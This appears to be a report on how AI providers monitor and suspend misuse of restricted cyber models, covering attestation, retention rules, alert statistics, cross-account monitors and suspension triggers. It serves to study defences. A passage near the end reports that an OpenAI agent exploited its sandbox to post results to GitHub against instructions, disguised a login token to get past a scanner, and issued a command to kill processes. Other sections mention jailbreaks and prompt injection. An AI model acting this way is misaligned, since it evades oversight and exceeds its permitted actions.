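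Confidential computing aims to protect plaintext during processing as well. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and shields its memory from the people who run the machine. The customer can use remote attestation to check what software is inside.

1. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software in the protected area, using the same kind of hash function as a hash chain.
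2. The chip signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer built into it.
3. The customer's system checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the version it has approved.
4. If both are correct, the customer's system sends the decryption key to the protected area. Otherwise the content stays encrypted.

Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* explains that attestation, which the messaging service uses, lets others verify the identity of a protected environment and the integrity of its code. If a customer has approved a scanner that looks only for misuse, attestation prevents the provider from secretly replacing it with one that copies business plans.

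But attestation cannot establish that the code it identifies is safe. Suppose the approved scanner has a fault that copies part of a prompt into the alert. The fingerprint still matches, so the customer's system releases the key and the provider receives the content. To prevent this, someone independent has to inspect the code, and the alert should have a fixed format with no free text.

Updates create another difficulty, because any change to the scanner changes its fingerprint. A customer that reviews every version may delay an urgent fix, but approving updates automatically means trusting the provider again. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists software updates among the unsolved problems, along with incidents, appeals and the question of whom the customer must still trust. *Private AI clouds are the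 future of inference* partly answers that last question. Users must still trust the hardware manufacturer, outside network operators and the abuse-monitoring system, so the guarantee is weaker than end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and the recipient can read a message.

Neither OpenAI's August preview nor Anthropic's September announcement mentions attestation. Without it, a customer has to rely on contracts, audits and the provider's word about what the software does with plaintext. The *Confidential Inference Paper*, by Anthropic and the security research group Pattern Labs, describes how the method could protect customers' data and the model. Anthropic has called its own work on this an early sketch. According to Metz, OpenAI is running an alpha test of private inference, which would hide prompts and responses from the company even while its systems process them.

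### Whether a customer can withhold or alter records

A customer that holds the records and the keys can obstruct an investigation of itself. It could delete a conversation, replace it with an innocent one, or withdraw the key needed to check it.

The provider can detect a deleted record if it keeps its own list of the records that should exist. According to Convective, OpenAI keeps such a list in its index, and the customer must set its storage not to delete records early. A withdrawn key is also easy to notice because the scanner stops working. To detect a substituted record, the provider would need to keep a fingerprint of the original as well as its location, just as someone outside a hash chain must keep a copy of its latest hash.

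In all these cases the provider learns that something is wrong and can suspend a firm whose records are missing, but it cannot reconstruct the conversation to see what the firm did. An honest firm could also lose records through a badly configured storage rule or an expired key, so missing records do not prove misuse.

Frequent checks leave less time to remove evidence. Turow told Metz that Anthropic's software would do "occasional 15-minute scans" of the stored data. That description leaves unclear how often the scans run and how far back each one looks. Help Net Security had noted in September that if the window is short, an attacker could benefit by spacing requests further apart.

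The risk depends on who is misusing the model. If a thief has stolen a firm's API key, or an employee is attacking a stranger's server, the firm has good reason to investigate and knows better than the provider who should be doing what. But if the firm's management is behind the attack, an alert sent to the firm warns the suspects, who also hold the evidence. The provider most needs to hear about the problem directly in that case, so Anthropic's own copy of the alert is important.

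### What a provider can decide from a safety signal

A safety signal gives a provider only the category and severity, so the provider cannot tell whether a penetration tester attacked a client's server or a stranger's. A metadata-only log has the same weakness.

If a firm's activity triggers a safety signal, the provider could ignore the signal and risk missing an attack, or suspend the firm and risk interrupting a legitimate test. It could also ask the firm to explain, but it would then depend on the firm's honesty or willingness to share content. Safety signals are least informative for the users trusted access was designed for, because their ordinary work often looks like an attack.

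A signal is more useful when few approved users would have a legitimate reason to trigger it. For example, a signal of biological weapons development from an account approved only for cyber work would justify quickly restricting the account. The provider can also combine signals with metadata, such as the time and network of the requests.

Attacks that use several customers' accounts are harder to detect. OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the risks that Private Safety Processing should address. But if an intruder uses keys stolen from three firms, each firm stores records of only its own part of the attack. The provider could link the three parts through signals and metadata, but it could not compare the conversations unless the scanner carried information from one firm's storage to another's. That would weaken the separation that customers asked for.

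CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) reports that Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, thought Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, whereas OpenAI wanted to keep the alert and leave the case with the customer. He considered OpenAI's design feasible, because security teams have long worked with derived signals, but expected it to be difficult to verify. In his view, zero retention shifts the burden of investigation to the customer rather than removing it.

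A large bank already has staff to handle alerts. A small penetration-testing firm may have nobody on duty when one arrives on a Saturday night, and may lack the skills to investigate a compromise of its own systems. Before June, a customer with ZDR did not need people to review prompts, because nobody stored them for review. With EFS, the customer has to staff the alert queue, according to Help Net Security.

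### Exceptions for safety investigations and legal duties

Under the standard rule, Anthropic deletes content after 30 days unless it is part of a safety investigation or the law requires the company to keep it. Anthropic can change or withdraw interim zero retention, including in response to misuse. Real-time classifiers and enforcement still apply to every request while interim zero retention is in place.

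OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for ZDR for particular customers, and its documentation describes two arrangements for such cases. Under the first, Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, OpenAI keeps the customer's content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and excludes it from human review unless the law requires such review. The documentation does not specify who holds the keys. If OpenAI can carry out a legally required review without the customer's help, then someone other than the customer can decrypt the content, and the protection would be weaker than the version OpenAI previewed in August.

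The second, Safety Retention, lets OpenAI keep content that its classifiers flag as a possible breach of its policies or the customer's agreement, and lets its staff read that content. OpenAI can impose it when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, and must give the customer written notice in advance. Advance notice is fair to honest customers, but it also gives a dishonest one time to stop or switch providers before OpenAI can read anything.

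Every option makes an exception for suspected child sexual abuse material. OpenAI scans images and files as customers submit them. If its classifier flags an image, the company keeps it for manual review, even under zero data retention (ZDR), citing its legal duty to report such material.

Even with zero data retention turned on, some OpenAI services, including stored conversations and uploaded files, keep data until someone deletes it. Data that a model sends to an outside tool falls under that tool's retention policy. A customer with a zero-retention agreement can therefore leave sensitive material in several places if its developers use these services or tools.

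Courts can also order a company to hand over the records it holds. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* cites the copyright lawsuit between the *New York Times* and OpenAI, in which OpenAI had to produce 20 million user chats. Keeping less content is a strong protection against such orders, since a company cannot produce a conversation it no longer has. If the customer holds the records, a court could order the customer to produce them.

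### Necessity and storage limitation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when prompts contain personal data, such as patients' names in a hospital's files. An organisation may then process only the personal data necessary for its purpose (data minimisation) and may not keep data that identifies people for longer than that purpose requires (storage limitation).

Preventing cyberattacks is a legitimate purpose, but a provider must also consider whether a less intrusive method would work. In June Anthropic could argue that it had no other way to link requests involving its most capable models. That argument weakened once both companies had systems that prevent their staff from reading content, at least for customers able to use them. It still matters whether those systems catch as many attacks, and the companies' announcements give no detection rates.

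The 30-day period raises the same issue. A thief with a stolen API key may use it within hours, so a few days of records could be enough, but an espionage group could spread its work over several months, and then 30 days would be too short. A provider could support its choice of period by publishing how far apart the linked requests were in confirmed cases of misuse. If most were within a week of each other, keeping everyone's prompts for 30 days would be hard to justify.

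If the records move to the customer, a hospital that kept no prompts under ZDR may now have 30 days of them in its own cloud account. Even encrypted prompts can contain personal data, so the hospital needs a reason to keep them, rules about who may read them and protection against theft. Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told CBINEWS that such systems might help organisations comply with the GDPR and with HIPAA, the US law on health records, but that this depends on how they are implemented and on guidance from regulators.

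Customers may also need to keep some records for longer than 30 days, because the EU AI Act will require at least six months of logs for high-risk systems. An organisation could reconcile this with storage limitation by deleting prompts and answers after 30 days and keeping only the metadata and fingerprints it needs for the log, provided these are detailed enough for the Act.

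## How records are turned into alerts

Most requests in a provider's logs will never be read by a person. Software scores them for signs of misuse and raises an alert when a score passes a threshold. The threshold is hard to set because nearly all users are honest, and honest users of a restricted cyber model routinely do work that looks criminal.

### Scoring one request at a time

The simplest monitor is a classifier that gives each request, or the model's answer to it, a score between 0 and 1. The provider chooses a threshold, and the classifier flags everything above it. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also flags more legitimate work.

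The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop advanced models, describes several ways to build a classifier. A provider can ask a language model whether a text is harmful, which is quick to set up but uses computing time and delays every request. A model trained specially for the job takes longer to develop but usually takes less computing to run. A provider can also use a probe, a small classifier that works on the numbers a model computes internally while it produces an answer. Probes add very little delay, but they generally need retraining for each new version of the model.

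People then review some of what the software flags. The Frontier Model Forum says that human reviewers may be better than software at judging ambiguous cases, at least for now, but that they are slow and it is hard to add many of them.

### What a single request cannot show

Some misuse, like the intruder's questions on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, is harmful only when the requests are taken together. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) cites people who used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. They asked for help with cover letters and interview questions, as any honest applicant might.

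The same problem arises when the user is honest. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that keeps acting after its user has told it to stop. The action may be harmless in itself and a violation only because of the earlier instruction.

To catch such cases, a monitor has to compare requests within a session (one conversation or one run of an agent), across everything an account has done, or across accounts that seem to belong together.

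| What the monitor compares | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it scores one request | An openly harmful request | Harm that depends on earlier requests |
| Requests in a session | A task that becomes harmful step by step, or an agent that ignores an instruction | Work that continues in a new session |
| Sessions in an account | A project spread over weeks, or a sudden change in how someone uses a key | Work divided between accounts |
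| Linked accounts | One campaign behind several accounts | Accounts with nothing visible in common |

Each step down the table requires the provider's software to store more information. A classifier can process only a limited amount of text at once, so monitors usually keep a summary, such as an account's most suspicious requests or the list of systems an agent has reached. *Magnet* (2026), a design for detecting misuse across sessions, focuses on what the user has obtained. It tracks the model's concrete outputs and the effects of its tool calls, because a user can easily claim a harmless purpose for any request. This is sensible for the general public, but it could flag the legitimate work of approved penetration testers, who are supposed to accumulate working exploits.

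When a provider's staff learn of a new kind of attack, they can also search stored logs for earlier cases that the classifiers missed.

### The base-rate problem

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alerts if misuse is rare. Suppose a general-purpose model handles 1,000,000 sessions, of which 10 are malicious. The monitor catches 90% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the legitimate ones. It raises 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so a reviewer who opens an alert has less than a 1% chance of finding misuse.

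The general formula is:

share of alerts that are true = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of sessions that are malicious, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. When p is tiny, the result depends mainly on f. In the example, raising the detection rate to 100% would add one true alert, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would remove about 900 false alerts.

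A false-positive rate of 0.1% may be realistic when most users are writing emails or ordinary software, but it is much less so for a restricted cyber model, whose users are paid by their clients to look for flaws, get around logins and write exploits. Suppose this model handles 100,000 sessions, again with 10 malicious ones, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of the legitimate sessions.

| | General model | Restricted cyber model |
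|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Malicious sessions | 10 | 10 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 5% |
| True alerts | 9 | 9 |
| False alerts | About 1,000 | About 5,000 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 0.9% | 0.2% |

These invented figures show how the difficulty arises. Malicious sessions are ten times as common among the restricted model's users, yet each alert is only about a fifth as likely to be right. If a reviewer needs ten minutes per alert, finding the nine true ones takes more than 800 hours. A provider that suspended every flagged session without review would stop nine attacks and interrupt about 5,000 legitimate sessions.

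With a higher alert threshold, the provider would lose true alerts along with false ones, because the most alarming sessions on a restricted cyber model are often skilled, authorised tests.

### How scope, identity and declared targets help

Only permission distinguishes an authorised test from an attack, so the most useful additional evidence concerns whether the user had permission. If customers declare their targets in advance, software can check the address in each tool call against the authorised scope before alerting a reviewer.

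Suppose this check clears 98% of the false alerts in the example and none of the true ones. Reviewers are then left with 9 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so roughly one alert in 12 is real, compared with fewer than one in 500 before. The remaining false alerts might come from mistyped addresses, or from a client who added a server without updating the paperwork.

The assumption that the check clears no true alerts is optimistic, because a thief who steals a tester's key might attack the tester's own client, whose machines are all within scope. Signs that someone else is using the key, such as requests from an unfamiliar network or a sudden change in the pattern of API calls, can help catch this. A dishonest customer might also invent a client and declare a stranger's servers as targets. To catch that, the provider has to confirm the scope with the owner of the servers.

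Some legitimate cyber work, such as reverse-engineering malware on an isolated machine, has no target to declare. As with biology, the provider then has to rely more on what it knows about the institution and the project.

A scope check needs the target's address, so it has to run wherever the customer's content is stored. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that access controls without detailed monitoring may be more appropriate for people who work with sensitive or classified information. A provider that forgoes detailed monitoring loses its best way to tell tests from attacks and relies more on its original vetting.

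### Adding up weak evidence

Several requests that support the same conclusion can together prove what a single request rarely does. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test, a method for weighing evidence as it accumulates. He designed it for factory inspectors, who wanted to reject a bad batch after checking as few items as possible.

For each request, the monitor estimates how likely its features would be if the user were malicious and how likely they would be if the user were legitimate. Dividing the first number by the second gives the likelihood ratio. The monitor takes the natural logarithm of each ratio and adds the results:

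S_n = ln(P(x_1 | malicious) / P(x_1 | legitimate)) + ... + ln(P(x_n | malicious) / P(x_n | legitimate))

In this formula, x_1 to x_n are the features of the first n requests. A request that fits legitimate work better than misuse has a negative logarithm and lowers the total. The monitor raises an alert when:

S_n ≥ ln((1 − β) / α)

The provider chooses α, the acceptable chance of raising an alert on a legitimate user, and β, the acceptable chance of missing a malicious one. With α = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the threshold is ln(900), or about 6.8.

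Suppose each request from an account adds 0.5 to its total because the request's features are about 1.65 times as likely if the user is malicious as if they are not. One such request would not justify suspending the account. After 13 requests the total is 6.5, still below the threshold. The fourteenth brings it to 7.0 and raises an alert.

Wald's full test also has a lower limit, at which it clears the user and stops. A provider cannot stop monitoring, because someone might steal a cleared account the next day. A later method, CUSUM (cumulative sum), continues monitoring and never lets the total fall below zero, so a year of honest use cannot outweigh the first signs of a theft. But if monitoring continues long enough, the total will cross the threshold by chance, so the provider has to decide how often it can tolerate a false alarm.

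The base-rate problem applies to sequential tests too. An α of 0.001 means the test flags about one legitimate user in 1,000, but the share of alerts that are correct also depends on how rare malicious users are. If one user in 10,000 is malicious, a user whose total has just reached 6.8 has only about an 8% chance of being malicious. The total would have to reach 9.2 for an even chance, which takes 19 requests worth 0.5 each.

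### When requests are not independent

Adding the logarithms is valid only if the requests are independent of each other, given whether the user is malicious. Among legitimate users, for example, one suspicious-looking request must not make another more likely.

Real work routinely breaks this assumption. A tester who checks the same flaw on 14 of a client's servers sends 14 nearly identical requests. If the classifier misjudges the first, it will probably misjudge the others in the same way, and the total will reach 7.0 from a single piece of evidence worth 0.5. Agents make this worse because they often retry a failed command many times. Colleagues on the same project also send related requests, as does anyone working through a standard checklist.

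A provider can reduce the problem by counting near-duplicates once, or by estimating the likelihood ratio for the whole sequence instead of multiplying separate ratios. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach to judge whether an AI agent will complete a task correctly. Because the scores of successive steps are generally not independent, the method trains a classifier for each step that uses all the scores so far, and converts its output into a ratio.

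If that ratio were exact, the chance of it ever reaching 1/α during a successful run would be at most α, however long the run lasted. For α = 0.001, the threshold is 1,000, or 6.9 on the logarithmic scale, almost the same as Wald's. But the ratio is only an estimate, so Sadhuka and colleagues set the threshold using runs whose outcome they already know. By their formula, keeping the false-alarm rate to at most 0.001 with 95% confidence requires at least 2,995 successful runs, and with fewer the method never raises an alert. A misuse monitor with the same limit would need about 3,000 sessions that someone has confirmed as legitimate, which a small access programme may not have.

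*E-valuator* was built to find mistakes, but Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested it on harmful conversations. They compared it with a simpler monitor that raises an alarm as soon as any score crosses a fixed, calibrated threshold. Both kept false alarms within the chosen limits, and the simpler monitor raised its alarms earlier. A version of E-valuator's sequential test caught the most on a set of conversations in which people had tried to make a model misbehave, but the simpler monitor did better on a second dataset.

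How many harmful cases the monitors caught depended heavily on the quality of the underlying scores. They caught nearly all of them in the second dataset, using a classifier trained for it, but fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations in the first, using Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier. The false-alarm guarantee holds only if live traffic resembles the calibration data, so a provider that calibrates its monitor on ordinary customers should expect far more false alarms from penetration testers.

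### Measured results for sessions and accounts

*NEXUS* (2026), a safety layer for agents that use tools, shows that a monitor can catch more when it remembers earlier turns in a session. The test used 120 sessions written for the purpose, 95 of them unsafe. When the system judged each turn separately, it missed the critical turn in all 95. With a memory of the sensitive items already exposed, the permissions gained, the number of unsafe attempts and the running cost, it caught all 95 and wrongly flagged none of the 25 legitimate sessions.

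The result is good evidence that the system needed memory, but weak evidence about false positives. A detector that wrongly flagged 11% of legitimate sessions would have about a 5% chance of flagging none in a sample of 25.

*DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector that carries information from one turn of a conversation to the next. The detector achieved an F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.67 for two openly available safety classifiers that lack this memory. F1 combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alerts that are correct. The researchers work for a company, Highflame, and the result still needs independent confirmation. F1 is also a poor guide to performance in real use, because it depends on how common attacks are, and they are far more common in the test data than in real traffic.

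To test detection across whole accounts, Brown and colleagues used biology and cybersecurity questions that leading models refuse, broken down into milder ones. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Llama Guard's AUC on single requests was 0.60, which rose to 0.76 after extra training on similar examples.

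They then simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 requests. The detector kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and judged them together. This raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama-3-70B, a larger model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 for the specially trained Llama Guard. Keeping more of a user's history therefore helps most when the model is good at connecting separate requests. Alerts became less reliable when harmful requests made up a smaller share of a user's activity.

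The experiment assumes that the provider can trace all of a person's requests to that person. This is doubtful on a public chatbot, where anyone can open a second account. It is more plausible under trusted access because the provider has checked each user's identity, although it would still mistake someone using a stolen or shared key for the key's owner.

### Measured results for linked accounts

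Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, dealt with campaigns that involve several accounts. They simulated 50 of them using security exercises and mixed the conversations into ordinary traffic from coding and web agents. Their monitor works in stages:

1. A standard classifier scores each request.
2. Software groups the request with similar ones from other accounts.
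3. If the request is suspicious enough, or suspicious requests have built up in its group, the software selects the most relevant ones.
4. A language model reads the selection and decides whether to refuse the request.

Few requests reached the last stage, so about 99% of the traffic had negligible extra delay. The table compares this monitor with a standard one that evaluates each conversation separately. A campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses at least one of its harmful requests.

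| Benign conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Benign conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Comparing activity across accounts clearly helps. At a more sensitive setting and with the heavier traffic, the monitor that does this caught 85.0% of campaigns while refusing something in 4.30% of benign conversations. To catch as many, the standard monitor had to refuse something in 9.01% of benign conversations. Six people also spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the cross-account monitor. It also helped against ordinary attempts to get around safeguards, because people reused similar prompts across accounts. Brown and colleagues still say that it does not solve the problem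 and that a determined attacker can hide evidence.

The false-positive rates are the bigger obstacle for a provider. At 1.47%, 1,470 of every 100,000 benign conversations would include a refusal. The heavier traffic in the study had 100 benign conversations per harmful one, while the restricted model in the earlier example had about 10,000 legitimate sessions per malicious one.

The study also counted all exploit exercises as misuse, while its benign traffic consisted of ordinary agent work. Customers in a programme such as Daybreak Red, however, have permission to develop exploits. Five testers at one firm working for the same client from separate accounts could look like a coordinated campaign, and a monitor of this kind would need information about their contract to avoid flagging them.

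### Whether the alert comes at the right time

To help prevent data theft, an alert should come before the data is taken but after the agent has done something harmful that a reviewer can assess. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) therefore measures timing as well as detection. The benchmark has about 6,200 synthetic transcripts of agents at work. Each harmful transcript is marked with the period from when the agent first commits to something harmful to when it carries out the overall goal.

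Researchers tested 17 monitor configurations and allowed each to flag up to 10% of the harmless transcripts. When a user had split a harmful task into steps, most configurations caught between 78% and 96% of cases, but the first alert fell inside the target window in only 14% to 50% of them. Nearly all the mistimed alerts came too early, often during preparation that did no direct harm. An early alert might still stop an attack, but preparation for an attack can be identical to preparation for an authorised test, so a reviewer would struggle to justify a suspension.

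The monitor's performance also depended on what it judged. Some transcripts involved prompt injection, where the harmful instruction came from a document or web page that the agent read while working for an honest user. On these cases, a monitor that judged the content of the whole conversation had an AUC of 0.52, hardly better than chance. The same model had an AUC of 0.985 when it judged only the agent's actions.

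Even monitors that focused on actions often flagged transcripts in which the agent refused. Pramod and colleagues created copies of the harmful transcripts in which the agent declined at the first harmful step. With most of the models tested, these monitors flagged between 28% and 48% of the copies. Alerts that don't account for refusals could lead reviewers to investigate a user who obtained nothing, although repeated attempts might deserve attention.

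One model wrote all the benchmark's continuations and simulated its tools, and AI raters marked where the harm began in the split tasks. A second model checked 40 transcripts and chose exactly the same starting point in 67.5% of them. The exact timing figures are therefore uncertain, but the gap between catching an attack and catching it at the right moment is too large for small labelling errors alone to explain.

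### OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents

OpenAI faced this problem with a model built to work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on 20 July 2026, reports that during limited internal use the model did things that the company's existing tests had not revealed.

In one case, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they met the same barrier. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login token, and the model disguised the token to get it past the scanner.

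OpenAI paused internal access to the model. Its existing controls checked one action at a time, so they could miss a series of actions that were acceptable individually but together did something nobody would have approved. The company turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. If the monitor finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who examines what happened and can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

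To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited internal access. When it published its account several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

OpenAI gave no detection or false-positive rates, so outsiders cannot compare the monitor with those in the studies. The replays did not reproduce the original situations exactly, and OpenAI rated severity itself. One missed action was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop on a machine, which did no damage because it timed out before it ran. OpenAI described the first version of the safeguards as deliberately conservative and was still tuning them to reduce unnecessary interruptions,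 which suggests that false alarms were common enough to be a nuisance.

The design suits an agent that strays from an honest user's instructions, because the user knows what they asked for and can quickly tell whether the alert is justified. A dishonest user would tell the agent to carry on, so for approved customers the provider would need its own copy of the alert and the power to keep the session paused.

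## What triggers a suspension and how far it reaches

When a monitor flags an account or pauses an agent, the provider has to decide whether to take further action and how many people it should affect. Pausing a session may delay one tester by a few minutes, while withdrawing a model cuts off everyone who uses it, including people defending hospitals and banks. Triggers settle part of this decision in advance by linking certain kinds of evidence to set responses.

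### Seven triggers

In the table, "documented" means a current programme describes both the trigger and the suspension. "Partly documented" means a programme forbids the conduct or requires the safeguard but does not describe an automatic suspension. "Proposed" triggers come from researchers' recommendations.

| Trigger | Evidence it needs | Typical error | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of a stolen credential | Use from a new place or in a new pattern, or a report from the owner | The owner is travelling or has automated a task | Partly documented |
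| Severe or accumulated misuse alert | One very serious request, or many weaker signs in one account | An authorised test looks like an attack | Documented |
| Action outside authorised scope | The target's address and the client's permission | The client moved a server and nobody updated the scope | Partly documented |
| Credible incident notice | Details that match the provider's log | The report is mistaken or malicious | Proposed |
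| New weakness in the safeguards | A method that works repeatedly on the live system | The method works only on trivial tasks | Proposed |
| Loss of logging or monitoring | Missing records, or a scanner that has stopped | A key expired or a cloud service failed | Partly documented |
| Legal order | A genuine order and a clear reading of whom it covers | The provider cuts off people the order does not cover | Binding whatever the programme's terms |

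The misuse alert has the most detailed public rules. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a page for developers, says that the company may temporarily revoke a customer's access to its specialised cyber models when suspicious activity in the customer's traffic exceeds set thresholds. The customer's software then receives an error message. The suspension lasts seven days, though a customer who thinks it is wrong can ask OpenAI to restore access sooner. OpenAI also blocks individual requests from customers with zero data retention. It does not give the thresholds, and it warns that it is still calibrating the system, which may flag legitimate research. It gave a similar warning about its Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

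The best evidence that credentials have been stolen comes from their owner. The contract for OpenAI's cyber programme requires customers to notify the company immediately if they know or reasonably suspect that someone else is using their access. Without such a report, a provider has to rely on changes in location or API use, and a penetration tester working from a client's office might produce both. The provider could ask the tester to sign in again with a hardware key, which takes a minute and would stop most thieves. When an automated program is using the account, nobody is there to sign in again, but the provider can disthe program's API key and leave the rest of the account alone.

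OpenAI also removes some users' access when there is no sign of theft. According to its help page, existing individual members had until 1 October 2026 to meet its hardware-key and account-security requirements or lose access.

The cyber programme's contract also allows OpenAI to suspend customers at its sole discretion, without a refund, so it can suspend them for acting outside the authorised scope. Detecting such activity is harder, and OpenAI asks customers to help. It advises them to check each action an agent proposes against the approved scope before the action runs, and to "fail closed when review is unavailable", meaning that an action is blocked if nothing can check it. A single command sent to an address one digit away from the client's is probably a typing error, but continuing to work on that machine after a warning is much stronger evidence of misuse.

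In *Deployment corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams recommended that companies also watch for outside evidence, such as user reports, news stories and warnings from security firms. In one of their invented scenarios, journalists discover that agents running on a company's model are destabilising a small country's government, and the company restores a limit on prompts per hour. For a restricted model, a notice is credible if it contains details the provider can check, such as the time of an attack and the address of the machine. The provider should be wary of acting on an accusation alone, because a competitor could use one to get a security firm suspended.

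A weakness in the safeguards puts every user's access in doubt, even for people who have done nothing suspicious. In a second scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, attackers use a leaked model to write prompts that defeat another company's filters faster than the company can repair them. The company withdraws its model from everyone. It considers keeping trusted customers connected, but decides against it because the attackers could break into their accounts.

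Real weaknesses are rarely clear-cut. Before Anthropic released Fable 5, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on almost any request, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test, and Anthropic released the model anyway. The company thinks it probably can't rule out such jailbreaks, so it aims to make them take enough time and resources that it can detect them before they are widely used. On that view, the right response to a partial jailbreak is to repair the safeguards and monitor more closely, and withdrawing the model makes sense only if the method takes few resources, works on realistic tasks and is already spreading. Safeguards can also become inadequate as a model grows more capable, even if no one breaks them. When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra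 had reached the company's highest level of cyber capability, it increased its testing of the model's safeguards.

Monitoring is already a condition of access to GPT-6 Cyber, but a scanner can fail after a customer has started work. If the provider leaves access open, it cannot see what the customer is doing. If it suspends access immediately, an ordinary cloud outage could disconnect hundreds of honest firms, and an attacker might disable a company's log storage to deprive its defenders of their AI tools. A short grace period, with the most dangerous functions switched off, would limit both risks.

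A provider that suspends access under a legal order does not have to judge whether anyone has misused the model. In 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after the country's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. An export-control order can go further and cover a whole model. The provider's main difficulty is working out which users the order covers, and if it cannot, it may have to suspend everyone.

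### From a blocked request to a withdrawn model

A provider can respond to these triggers in several ways, from refusing a single request to shutting off the model.

| Response | Who loses what | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Block a request | One user loses one answer | The request is dangerous in itself |
| Switch to a weaker model | One user gets less capable help | The topic is risky but the purpose may be legitimate |
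| Limit the rate | One user or project works more slowly | The danger comes from volume |
| Freeze tool use or a session | One agent stops acting | An agent may be going beyond its instructions |
| Remove the access tier | A user or firm goes back to the ordinary model | The provider no longer trusts the approval |
| Suspend the organisation | All its staff lose access | The provider cannot isolate the person responsible, or suspects the management |
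| Withdraw the model | Everyone loses access | The safeguards have failed for all users, or the law requires it |

The response has to fit the danger. A rate limit of 100 requests an hour, for example, would hardly affect someone typing questions, but it would slow an agent that tries thousands of passwords or exploits. It would do little in biology, where one detailed answer might be all a malicious user needs.

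O'Brien, Ee and Williams set out an early version of this range in a 2023 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They described five kinds of "deployment correction": restrictions on users, limits on frequency of access, limits on capabilities or features, restrictions on what people may use the model for, and shutdown. Companies could combine them, for instance by limiting most customers to a few prompts an hour while exempting the emergency services. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeated the list and added that the corrections would work only with set thresholds and continuous logging.

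In 2023, withdrawing a model was relatively easy because few businesses depended on one. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta took down its science model Galactica after three days. They worried that companies would hesitate to withdraw models once customers had built products on them. Companies still withdraw models, however. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and later restored it, according to notices on the models' launch page. The suspension notice included an apology to customers.

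OpenAI lets customers attach a separate identifier to each person who uses their account, and whether they do so can determine how far a suspension reaches. If a customer has already added identifiers, OpenAI can suspend only the person whose requests were flagged, after human review and warnings. If not, it may suspend the entire organisation. A security firm with 200 testers could lose access for a week because of one of them if its developers left out the identifiers.

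Users can also lose a tier because of a provider's mistake. In August, OpenAI removed Daybreak Blue from some individual users after it found a fault in its verification process. It accepted the error was its own, but the users it asked to verify again had to reapply under the current requirements, with no guarantee of regaining access.

### Switching to a weaker model

Switching models is less drastic than refusing, because the user still gets an answer. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, it fell back to Opus 4.8 for cyber, biology and chemistry requests, and Anthropic told users about each switch. Anthropic handled suspected attempts to copy Fable's abilities into a rival model the same way. It said the switch happened in under 5% of sessions on average. The company had set the classifiers that trigger the switch cautiously, and acknowledged they would catch some harmless requests.

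OpenAI had already used this method with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, its monitors sent high-risk traffic to the older GPT-5.2. The checks applied to whole accounts, and users could get the stronger model back by joining the trusted access programme. OpenAI planned to check individual requests instead in most cases, so that users' harmless requests would not be switched. OpenAI says even approved Daybreak members may see a message that it has sent their request to a fallback model.

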